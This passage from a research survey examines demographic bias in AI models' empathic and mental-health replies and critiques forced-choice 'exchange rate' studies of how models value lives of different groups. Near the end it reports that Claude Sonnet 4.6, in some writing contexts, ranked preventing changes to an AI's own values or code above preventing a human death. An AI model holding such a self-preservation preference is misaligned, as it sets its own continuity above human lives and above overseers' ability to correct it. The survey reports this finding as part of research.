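| Validates the writer's feelings | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Considers personal and cultural circumstances | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Gives safe advice | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Seems authentic | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

ChatGPT validated feelings much more often than the Reddit users did, but its replies seemed less authentic. All three raters said they could easily tell the models' replies from people's, and described the models' as long, repetitive and generic. Lissak and colleagues call this "fake empathy" and say the impression grows stronger with repeated exposure. Someone who writes to a chatbot every evening might come to feel the same way, and a score for a single reply wouldn't show that. The added instructions raised ChatGPT's authenticity score by a third, so a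 machine-written reply doesn't have to seem inauthentic.

Automatic scoring with GPT-4 did not detect this problem. GPT-4 agreed with the raters' majority view on validation (kappa 0.60) as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.56). It agreed with them much less on authenticity (0.25), and it gave almost every model a perfect or nearly perfect score.

A warm reply can also be dangerous. In a separate case study, ChatGPT suggested that an ultra-Orthodox Jewish teenager consider talking to a trusted rabbi or another religious leader. Lissak and colleagues point out that religious leaders in that community might recommend conversion therapy, which is linked to suicide. When a boy in Afghanistan asked whether to tell his school friends about his sexual orientation, ChatGPT didn't mention that he could face the death penalty.

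The study included no posts from a comparison group, so these results don't show that queer teenagers get worse support than other teenagers. The raters shared an identity with the teenagers but hadn't asked for the help themselves.

### A field study with 15,531 people

*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from people who had sought help themselves. Ashish Sharma, who had earlier led the work on EPITOME, and his colleagues built a tool for cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy for changing negative thoughts. They put it on Mental Health America's website, where visitors aged 13 or over could choose to use it.

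The visitor writes down a negative thought, such as "I'll never be a nurse", describes the situation behind it and rates the strength of the emotion from 1 to 10. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) then suggests which of 13 "thinking traps" the thought falls into, such as predicting the future. It also offers three reframed thoughts, for example "I failed this exam, but I did well on the ward and I can resit." The visitor chooses one, edits it or writes a new one, and can ask for more suggestions. At the end, the visitor rates the emotion again and rates how much the new thought helped from 1 to 5.

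Of 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 15,531 completed the final survey. The main analysis included 1,922 people. In that analysis, 68% reported that their negative emotion had weakened, and the average drop was 1.90 points. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the tool, but no group went without it. Some of the drop might have happened without the tool, since people who seek help when especially upset may well be calmer a few minutes later.

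Demographic questions were optional, and the comparisons between groups include between 911 and 958 people, depending on the question, far fewer than the headline figure. The table gives results for some of the groups.

| Group | People | Drop in emotion | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the comparison | – | 1.89 | 3.19 |
| Women | 646 | 1.92 | 3.21 |
| Men | 258 | 2.19 | 2.95 |
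| Non-binary people | 54 | 1.94 | 3.30 |
| Aged 13–14 | 146 | 1.84 | 2.94 |
| Aged 15–17 | 149 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| Aged 35–44 | 109 | 2.15 | 3.40 |
| Middle-school education | 120 | 1.80 | 2.89 |
| Graduate education | 211 | 2.30 | 3.47 |
| Asian | 216 | 1.91 | 3.08 |
| Black or African American | 47 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 76 | 1.97 | 3.43 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 50 | 1.90 | 2.90 |
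| White | 438 | 2.05 | 3.12 |
| "Other" race | 48 | 0.78 | 3.06 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the tool was less effective for men, whose helpfulness ratings were significantly below average (p = 0.016). But men's negative emotion fell slightly more than women's. Although that difference could easily be due to chance, it gives no reason to think men got less relief, and they may have just been stricter raters.

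Race had no consistent link to outcomes. The most notable exception was the group who gave their race as "Other", whose emotion fell by 0.78 points, 58.73% less than the average. The p-value of 0.0058 implies that the true shortfall was probably between about 0.3 and 1.9 points. However, nine racial groups and five outcomes make 45 comparisons, and about two would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Three did, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for 45 tests. People in the "Other" group also found their new thoughts about as helpful as everyone else did, and they may have little in common with each other.

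Black participants did slightly better than average on both measures in the table. There were only 47 of them, so their average drop in emotion is uncertain by about 0.8 points in either direction, and a moderate disadvantage is still possible.

The evidence about age is much stronger. Under-18s gave significantly lower ratings for helpfulness and three other outcomes, though their drop in emotion was not significantly smaller. Part of the gap could come from differences in the troubles people brought. Thoughts about work and parenting, which are mostly adult concerns, got helpfulness ratings of 3.54 and 3.69, while thoughts about loneliness got 2.74. Education was closely tied to age, so the low ratings from people with a middle-school education may largely reflect their age.

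To test one possible reason teenagers found GPT-3's suggestions less helpful than adults did, Sharma and colleagues had the model rewrite them in simpler, more casual language for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Helpfulness ratings rose from 2.77 to 3.17 among 148 people aged 13 to 14, and from 2.76 to 3.19 among 174 people aged 15 to 17. Both increases were significant (p < 0.005) and brought the teenagers' ratings roughly up to the overall average. The 760 adults in the trial showed no significant change. Because assignment was random, the two halves were unlikely to have brought different troubles, so the new wording very probably caused the increase in the teenagers' ratings.

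Participants who asked the tool to help them work out next steps reported better results on all five outcomes than those who didn't. They chose this option themselves, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a reply with more advice and less warmth is worse support.

Nearly two-thirds of participants left before the final survey. If teenagers who disliked the tool left sooner than adults who disliked it, the true gap would be larger than the gap in the ratings. The study also measured feelings immediately after one use, and Sharma and colleagues expect outcomes to change as models improve.

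### The reader's identity and the help-seeker's identity

People can also differ in how they judge the same reply. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked 116 Americans to rate replies to fictional people with post-traumatic stress. One of them says, "I had a panic attack at the grocery store. It was so embarrassing." Eight small models (0.5 to 5 billion parameters) wrote replies before and after extra training on such dialogues. A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote replies for comparison.

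The raters scored each reply's empathy from 1 to 5. Those who weren't White consistently gave higher scores:

| Model | Non-White raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.81 | 3.53 |
| Granite 3.1, before training | 3.68 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), before training | 3.56 | 3.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. About 76 raters were White and 40 were not. If raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap between the two groups is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, more than any gap in the table. The consistency across models adds little evidence, because the same people rated every model and a few generous raters could have raised every score. BN and colleagues also combined all non-White raters into one group, which could hide differences between, for example, Black and Asian raters.

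Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. Raters over 60 scored two of the small models higher than younger raters did, by 0.15 and 0.18 points. The reported p-values, 0.004 and 0.002, probably overstate the evidence, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's many ratings as independent observations. The first effect is small (a Cohen's d of 0.16), and a p-value of 0.004 would require about 1,300 independent observations.

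Even a firm result here would say nothing about whether a model treats Black help-seekers worse. Every rater saw replies to the same fictional people, so only the reader's identity varied. The difference between the designs is easier to see in symbols:

rating = Y(R(w), p)

Ratings can differ between groups because the model replies differently to different writers, or because people rate the same reply differently. An audit changes the writer and keeps the judges the same. The post-traumatic stress study kept the replies the same and changed the raters. In the field study, people rated the replies to their own messages, so it could not separate the two effects.

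Suppose a tool's replies to Black users are worse by 0.2 points, but Black users rate any reply 0.2 points higher than White users do. A field study would find equal ratings and miss the problem. If Black users instead rated any reply lower than White users do, the study would find a gap even if the replies were equally good. To separate reply quality from rating habits, researchers could have people from each group rate replies written to their own group and to others, without knowing which is which. Help-seekers' ratings still matter because they record how the support felt to the people who needed it.

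### Generic comfort for LGBTQ+ users

Interviews can uncover failures that researchers hadn't thought to put in a questionnaire, though they can't measure a gap precisely. For *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly.

Some of the LGBTQ+ participants had few other sources of support. One came out to friends, who said being gay was abnormal, then asked a chatbot whether it was normal and found its answer comforting. A lesbian rehearsed coming out to her brother by having the chatbot play him. The real conversation went as well as the rehearsal, but she said expecting the same reaction had been risky.

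The support often went no further than comfort. One man told a chatbot that colleagues picked on him for being gay and no longer invited him to lunch. It advised him to quit his job and try to improve himself. A woman asked whether it was wrong to be bisexual and got a whole paragraph saying it was fine to identify that way. EPITOME might well score the second reply highly for its reassurance, but she thought the chatbot's advice was too general to help.

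Of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants, 15 were dissatisfied with the lack of personalisation, compared with 5 of the 13 straight participants. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference (p is about 0.02), but the interviews could have contributed to it, because the researchers asked LGBTQ+ participants how chatbots dealt with their identity and asked the others no comparable questions. A straight person asked about an immigrant background or a disability might have had similar complaints.

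The two groups may also have wanted different things. One straight man liked getting 10 or 15 general suggestions to choose from, but the same list could be much less useful to someone whose family might throw them out. A counterfactual test would count identical replies as equal treatment even if they helped one person much less.

Some of the complaints may be out of date. One straight participant said the chatbot would forget her details by the next day, which is less likely now that major assistants have memory.

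### Support in someone else's language and culture

*The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 interviews with people from several continents who used chatbots for mental-health support. Some felt they had to write in English although another language came more naturally when they were upset. Jiho (all names are pseudonyms) speaks fluent Korean but used English because ChatGPT handled Korean honorifics and cultural nuances poorly. Mina said ChatGPT's Korean read like a translation and that she could recommend it only to people fluent in English, which ruled out her parents.

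Comparing replies to the same message in several languages, such as Korean and English, would miss part of this problem, because Jiho's disadvantage began when he had to describe his distress in a second language. People who can't write in English might give up on the chatbot, and an audit of replies would not include them.

Advice also sometimes didn't fit the user's culture. ChatGPT suggested that Umar, in Nigeria, see a therapist. He said, "We don't really have therapists here." People around him would first have told him to pray. Aditi, in India, got advice about family that assumed Western relationships. Jiho compared ChatGPT to a helpful person from California who didn't know his culture.

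That same American outlook helped Mina, who is bisexual. Her parents made hostile remarks about LGBTQ people, and she found ChatGPT more accepting. A chatbot that adapted fully to a Korean user's presumed culture might not have offered her that acceptance, so cultural fit can't mean agreement with the majority view in someone's country.

Some people felt that the chatbot understood them, while others found its empathy artificial. Jiho trusted friends' advice more than the chatbot's because friends bore some responsibility for what they advised. Ashwini was overwhelmed by work and needed rest, but the chatbot kept offering productivity tips. It told Aditi to relax and watch a film, which she found helpful even though she knew the advice was a cliché.

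Song and colleagues deliberately recruited people with varied backgrounds, so the interviews show that these problems occur but not how often. The complaints about Korean may no longer apply to current models. The problem with therapists in Nigeria is less likely to disappear as a model's grammar improves, because it depends on the model's assumptions about the user's surroundings.

### What counsellors and psychologists noticed

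People seeking help may not recognise bias in a reply, especially if they don't know what good counselling looks like. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Brown University worked with people who had that knowledge. Seven trained peer counsellors acted as clients in 110 sessions between May 2023 and October 2024. They used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all instructed to follow cognitive behavioural therapy. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, made by giving a model the client's side of real conversations.

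The reports of bias concern culture, religion and gender:

- A user from the Global South was distressed because looking after themselves conflicted with their family's values. The model steered them towards independence and personal boundaries, although they were worried about their role in the family.
- A user described shame about a ritual from a minority faith, and the message triggered an automatic warning. The counsellors said that such practices were sometimes treated as extremist content.
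- One counsellor found that messages about female perpetrators were often flagged as violations of the platform's terms. When the counsellor described a male perpetrator, the session continued.

The psychologists independently noticed the cultural problem. One said that in a simulated session the model had completely missed the client's cultural and religious background. The evidence on gender and religion is weaker because it comes only from the counsellors' accounts of their own sessions. Iftikhar and colleagues give no counts for either, and the counsellors didn't systematically compare messages that differed only in gender or religion. The researchers also acknowledge that the gender difference may have come from the platform's moderation rather than the model. The effect on a person who is cut off while describing abuse by a woman is the same either way, but a developer would need to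 know which part to fix.

All of those models are now old. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on ethical problems in mental-health support in China, including 100 scenarios about fairness, respect, autonomy and well-being. The first reply contained a violation in 26% of cases, and 59% of the conversations that began acceptably contained one later. These figures don't separate discrimination from other failures of respect, or one group of users from another. But they suggest that testing only first replies, as OpenAI's study of names did, could miss much of the unfair treatment people encounter in longer conversations.

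## Forced choices between the lives of different groups

Instead of scoring replies, some researchers test for demographic bias by repeatedly asking a model to choose between outcomes such as saving some people from Nigeria and saving some from the United States. From its choices they calculate an exchange rate, the number of lives in one group that the model treats as equal to one life in another. These rates can exceed ten to one, while the gaps between groups in the warmth of replies are often a few hundredths of a point. If the choices reflected how a model treats people in general, a help-seeker from a less favoured group might reasonably expect a colder reply.

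### From paired choices to an exchange rate

The method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The model is given two observations about the state of the world and must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. For example, one option might be that 500 people from one country are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 600 people from another are. The researchers ask each question ten times in each order because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

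They then give each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. The utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ², and the chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, such as 50% for 0 and about 84% for 1. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. GPT-4o's choices were therefore far from arbitrary, at least on this kind of question.

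To compare groups, Mazeika and colleagues ask about several numbers of lives, N, and fit a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 is 0, and a measures how much the number of people matters. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility.

The exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose utility equals that of one person from another. In an invented example, the utility of saving N people is U(N) = 0.6 ln N + 1.0 for group A and U(N) = 0.6 ln N + 0.2 for group B. Saving one person from group A has a utility of 1.0. Group B reaches that utility when 0.6 ln N + 0.2 = 1.0, which gives ln N = 1.33 and N = 3.8. In the model's choices, one life from group A therefore counts as much as 3.8 lives from group B.

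When the two curves have the same slope, the calculation reduces to

exchange rate = exp( (b_A − b_B) / a )

The exchange rate depends heavily on the slope a. If the model's choices responded half as strongly to the number of lives, with a = 0.3, the same gap of 0.8 between the groups would give a rate of 14.4 instead of 3.8. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of lives.

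If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives compared. Suppose group B's slope is 0.5 and group A's is still 0.6. One life from group A then equals about 5 from group B, but 100 lives from group A equal about 1,240 from group B, or 12 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure, and they drop a group from the results if the curve fits its utilities poorly.

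### GPT-4o's ranking of countries

GPT-4o's choices ranked lives by country, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A similar test of religions ranked Muslims first and Christians last, with roughly ten Christian lives valued the same as one atheist life.

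They interpret these rates as "deeply ingrained biases". GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, but they argue that the preference is implicit in its choices and becomes visible only when many are analysed together. More broadly, they believe that large models have developed coherent values of their own, which guide their behaviour.

In support of this, they show that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after a long software log. They measured this stability as a correlation between two sets of utilities. But a correlation across outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and receiving a kayak can stay high even if the small gaps between countries change. The exponential in the exchange rate magnifies those changes. In the example with groups A and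 B, narrowing the gap from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve the rate, from 3.8 to 1.9, even though a change of 0.4 is small compared with the range of the fitted utilities, which run from about −3 to 3.

### When the prompt states who dies

A pseudonymous commentator, nostalgebraist, reran the tests with the code Mazeika and colleagues released and objected to the wording of the question. In the prompt, some people from one country are saved in option A and some from another country in option B, but there is no statement that choosing A means the people in B will die. A model could therefore treat the question as a choice between two pieces of good news.

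To test this, nostalgebraist stated the deaths in each option, for example that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die. The table shows the relative value of one life implied by GPT-4o's choices under each wording, with Japan set at 1 for countries and atheists at 1 for religions.

| Group | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
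| Muslims | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheists | 1 | 1 |
| Christians | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Nigerian life was worth about 12 American lives with the original wording, but only about 2 with the deaths stated. The order of the groups stayed the same, so there may well be a real preference, but most of its apparent size came from the wording. The remaining rates are also uncertain, and nostalgebraist wasn't sure that the remaining gap between Christians and atheists was more than noise.

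Results from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, give some support to the idea that models read the options as news. In one trial it usually preferred receiving $30 to a stranger being saved from terminal illness, and explained that the money would be of tangible benefit to it. When the option with the money also stated that the stranger dies, it chose the stranger's life more than 99.9% of the time. This example is unreliable, though, because Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, couldn't reproduce the preference for money, and when nostalgebraist repeated the original question, the model's chance of choosing the life was sometimes 40% and sometimes 90%.

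nostalgebraist also pointed out that news of a rescue carries other information. If an American is saved from malaria, then an American had malaria, which is rare and could mean an outbreak. Someone could prefer to hear that a Nigerian had been saved without valuing Nigerians more. Mazeika replied that the questions mention only terminal illness, which is common everywhere. That largely answers the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why stating the deaths made the ratio between Nigeria and the United States nearly six times smaller.

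In response to the main objection, Mazeika said the team had deliberately asked about states of the world rather than whom to save, but accepted that they should have made this clearer. He argued that wording that states the deaths describes a different state of the world, so the utilities needn't be identical. He also said the rates were robust to a milder change, which added that the people "would otherwise die".

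His most important concession was that the rates move much closer to 1 when the model reasons before it answers. He compared this to the difference between people's snap judgements and their considered ones, and said the results would soon be in the paper. They aren't in the revised version that Mazeika and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. That version still gives the figure of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life and still describes the biases as deeply ingrained. But a new limitations section acknowledges that the prompts describe changes from an unstated starting point and that each model may assume a different one.

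The claim about reasoning matters because many current assistants reason before they reply, but without published figures, readers cannot tell whether "much closer to 1" means 1.1 or 3.

### Race, sex and immigration status

In October 2025 another pseudonymous writer, Arctotherium, used a similar method to test newer models and more kinds of group. Most of them valued white people's lives far below those of other races. These are some of the results:

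| Model | Race | Sex or immigration status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 Black life = 8 white lives; 1 South Asian life = 18 white lives | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 Black lives = 100 white lives | 1 man = about two-thirds of a woman |
| GPT-5 | 1 non-white life = about 20 white lives | 1 immigrant = 2 to 3 native-born Americans |
| GPT-5 Mini | white lives valued less | 1 woman = 4.35 men |
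| DeepSeek V3.1 | much like GPT-5 | 1 native-born American = 4.33 skilled immigrants |
| Grok 4 Fast | roughly equal | men and women roughly equal |

Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only model that came close to valuing everyone equally. Arctotherium suspects that xAI intended this, because equal treatment fits Musk's stated views, but has no direct evidence. Grok's near-equal result shows that the method doesn't produce large gaps by itself.

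The results for immigrants suggest that the wording used for each group strongly affected the models' choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group in the immigration test and "illegal aliens" less than any except agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, although the two phrases describe the same people. GPT-5 valued a legal immigrant about 33 times as highly as an ICE agent, and an "illegal alien" about 3 times as highly. It valued all the other kinds of immigrant, including undocumented ones, about as highly as legal immigrants, so changing the name for the same people changed their value about elevenfold. This is roughly as large as the difference nostalgebraist found between Nigeria and the United States with the original wording.

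The low value that models place on "white" lives could partly have the same explanation. Writers who use "white" to describe a group are often discussing privilege or racism, and a model may have learned a negative association with the word. One reader of the results proposed testing this by comparing white people with "Americans with German ancestry". A much higher score for the second group would suggest that the gap is due more to the label than to the people it describes. Training that discourages open bias against minorities is another possible cause.

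Arctotherium's method is so close to the original that nostalgebraist's objection about unstated deaths probably applies to it too. All these models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues didn't let models say that two outcomes were equally good. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much this mattered with GPT-4o and the same 11 countries. GPT-4o compared every pair of countries three times in each order, for a total of 330 comparisons. In one version, it rated its preference on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side. In the other, it used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

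On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding may be due more to the test than to the model.

GPT-4o's consistent ranking of countries needs an explanation beyond the forced choice itself, even if the model declines to rank them when it can. If GPT-4o had no leaning, its choices should have produced no consistent ranking once the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues show what indifference looks like when GPT-4o has to choose between money and a car. It always took the car over $1,000 and always took $10,000 over the car. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first, so the two orders cancelled out.

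GPT-4o could also have learned to give the neutral answer. Developers train models to treat people equally, and "No preference" is the obvious acceptable answer to a question about whose life matters more. This explanation fits Mazeika and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o may deny its preferences when asked directly.

Neither experiment settles how much GPT-4o would sacrifice for a preferred group. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, and don't appear to have varied the number of lives. A model might pick "No preference" between one American and one Japanese person, yet still choose one Japanese person over five Americans. Finding out would require a test that both offers a neutral answer and varies the number of lives.

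### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two outcomes with no context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) made the choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth version contained only the question. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues let the model write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) of reasoning before it chose.

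Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral each made 122,500 forced choices among 50 outcomes. Fourteen of the outcomes were about human life, such as preventing one death in each of seven world regions. The others were about money, animals, world events and AI systems.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero, then divided one outcome's utility by the other's to get an exchange rate for each pair. For the median pair, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, an outcome could be worth 1.5 times as much as another in one context and 3.7 times as much in a different one.

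The factor of 2.47 covers all 50 outcomes, so it doesn't specifically measure trades between lives in different regions. It is also a ratio of utilities, not a number of lives. In the earlier example, saving one person had a utility of 1.0 for group A and 0.2 for group B, a ratio of 5, while the exchange rate in lives was 3.8. The factor therefore can't be applied directly to the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Trhlik and colleagues measured human lives against money, the value of a life varied by a factor of 1.89 between contexts.

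Chance also contributes, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always be above the lowest. But a related experiment suggests that context has an effect of its own. Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare countries on questions such as which has the cooler people. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's rankings in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output.

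The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Among the human-life outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept almost the same order in every context, with correlations of at least 0.96, while the lowest correlation for Alibaba's Qwen3 was 0.42. Yet Claude's exchange rates across all outcomes shifted more than any other model's, by a factor of 3.68 for the median pair. nostalgebraist also found a stable ranking with unstable exchange rates in GPT-4o.

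Context could even change whether preventing a death ranked first. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues did not test conversations with someone in distress. The rates changed so much between a school essay and a vlog that there is little reason to assume the rates from a bare question would hold in such a conversation.

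### The 2026 values dashboard

*Utility Engineering* was written mostly by people who work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. In 2026 the center published the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a website with results from newer models. It shows how Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 rank prominent people, companies and countries.

These rankings come from two questions about countries, neither of which mentions lives. One is about which country's growing influence the model would more welcome, and the other is about which country it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could distrust a government and still value the lives of the people under it as much as anyone's, so the rankings don't update the nationality result. They are easy to mistake for an update because the dashboard uses a similar method of paired choices and its data files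 have "exchange_rates" in their names.

The Center for AI Safety converts the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. A country rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of being chosen over it. The ratings measure how consistently the model chooses one country over another, not how many lives in one it would give up to save a life in the other. On the dashboard, unlike in the original tests, the model gives a brief reason before it chooses, although its longer "thinking" mode is switched off.

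One question on the dashboard, "Who do you care about more?", is closer to the subject of empathy. But models answer it about pairs of public figures, and a model's stated feelings about a head of state or a billionaire are a poor guide to how it would respond to a stranger who can't sleep.

### Do the favoured groups get warmer replies?

In the available results, the groups whose lives a model favours most in forced choices often get less warm replies than other groups. This suggests that a single underlying preference does not control both behaviours.

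| Groups compared | Choices between lives | Supportive replies |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian and English-speaking | GPT-4o valued Chinese and Japanese lives above British and American ones | Four models from 2024 and early 2025 asked Confucian personas fewer questions than English-speaking ones and were less warm to them |
| Black and white | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 valued Black lives far above white ones | GPT-4 (2023) was less warm to Reddit posters it had labelled Black |
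| Women and men | Most of the 2025 models valued women above men | The same four models from 2024 and early 2025 were very slightly warmer to female personas |

The forced choices and the replies go in the same direction only for the comparison of women and men, where the gap in warmth is small enough that much of it could be chance. For East Asian and Black people, they go in different directions.

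This disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two columns mostly come from different models and use different cues, such as "people from Japan" and a user who claims to belong to "Confucian culture". The audit of GPT-4 is also limited because the Black and white posters may have written about different troubles. Mazeika et al., Khan et al. and Trhlik et al. recorded choices between outcomes, while Gabriel et al. and Malik et al. scored replies. None of these studies compared the two measurements in one model.

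A few models, including GPT-4o mini, appear in both kinds of research. GPT-4o mini favored some nationalities over others in nostalgebraist's tests with the original wording. Malik and colleagues found that it asked Confucian personas far fewer questions than English-speaking ones, though it was almost equally warm to both. In OpenAI's study of user names, the tone of GPT-4o mini's replies did not differ significantly by race. These experiments were separate and covered different groups, so their results can't be combined into one test, but they show that a model's ranking of nationalities reveals little about the tone of its replies.

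Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a more direct comparison because it was included in both Arctotherium's tests and the pain study by Young and Matthews, although the pain study's task was medical, not emotional. In Arctotherium's tests, its choices implied that it valued a Black life about 12 times as highly as a white one. The pain study found no meaningful differences by race in the models' ratings of severity. If the preference influenced everything the model did, some sign of it should have appeared in those ratings. The few differences the study did find favoured Black patients, as the forced choices would predict, but they were too rare to be strong evidence.

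A model's supportive replies may also differ from its forced choices because a forced choice gives one group more only by giving another less. A chatbot that comforts a man from Ohio takes nothing away from a woman in Lagos, and it can be equally kind to both. Supportive replies are therefore more like the test in which Khan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer. A leaning that appears only when a model has to break a tie might never affect its replies.

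Mazeika and colleagues do have some evidence that preferences from forced choices can predict what a model writes when it isn't restricted to "A" or "B". They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and compared its free-text answers with the utilities they had already fitted to its forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the model still had to pick one option and leave the rest, so this doesn't show that the preferences would affect the warmth of a message to one person.

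Researchers could test directly, and at fairly little expense, whether these preferences carry over to empathy. They could measure one current model's exchange rates for a set of nationalities, using questions that state the deaths and allow a neutral answer, and then have the model reply to the same messages of distress from people of those nationalities. If the preferences carried over, people from the countries with the highest rates would also get the warmest replies. With eleven countries, the test could detect only a strong relationship, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant. Using fifty countries would lower that threshold to about 0.28.

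Even a clear correlation could arise because the connotations of a country's name affect both measures. To test whether one causes the other, researchers could retrain the model until its exchange rates were equal and see whether the gap in warmth changed. Without such evidence, they cannot reliably predict from a low exchange rate that Americans or white people will get colder support, or from a high one that Nigerians or Black people will get warmer support.

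## Possible causes of the differences

A gap in expressed empathy could come from the human replies in a model's training data, from the model misjudging the writer's feelings or paying too much attention to their identity, from later training, or from how empathy is scored. Several of these causes may operate at once, but they predict different patterns, so the existing results fit some explanations better than others.

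### Imitation of people

People tend to feel less empathy for members of other groups than for members of their own. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) cites experiments in which group membership affected how people perceived someone else's pain. It also cites the psychologist Mina Cikara and colleagues, who argue that people can have strong motives not to care about an outsider. If forum users comfort some groups less warmly, a model that learns from their replies might do the same.

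Hou and colleagues tested whether models had learned this bias. They gave four open models a persona, such as "You are a white person", and 6,050 short accounts of emotional experiences. The prompt also stated which group the person in the account belonged to, for example by describing a Black person who felt sad about job rejections. The model then estimated how strongly that person had felt the emotion, from 0 to 100.

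The estimates were usually higher when the persona and the person shared a race, nationality or religion. Averaged over all the tests, the gap was 2.11 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 in Qwen2 7B, 0.77 in Mistral 7B and 0.13 in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap for race was about 27 points on the 100-point scale with the simplest instructions. The gap in that model grew with instructions to follow the persona strictly.

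The models were role-playing, and a support chatbot normally has no race or religion. The smaller models had evidently learned that people favour their own group, but they may not show this bias when they answer as an assistant.

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) provides more direct evidence that training text can create group bias. Researchers trained older models further on partisan tweets, after which the models' sentences about the other side were almost seven times as likely to be negative as their sentences about their own. Removing half of the hostile tweets reduced the bias only slightly. Support forums are far less hostile than partisan Twitter, but the result suggests that partly filtering biased replies out of the training data might not be enough.

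If models imitate people, both should show similar gaps in empathy when they answer the same message. In the counterfactual test by Gabriel and colleagues, crowdworkers were less warm to Black writers than to White ones, while GPT-4 was about equally warm to both. The test used only eleven posts, so it can't rule out a small inherited bias, but GPT-4 showed little sign of copying a gap as large as the human one.

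### A template for comfort

A model might not copy human bias if it copies only the most typical human reply. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled ten tactics in replies to Reddit posts, including validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. The models' replies usually followed one sequence. They restated the problem and validated the person's feelings, sometimes after an "I'm so sorry", then alternated advice or information with more reassurance.

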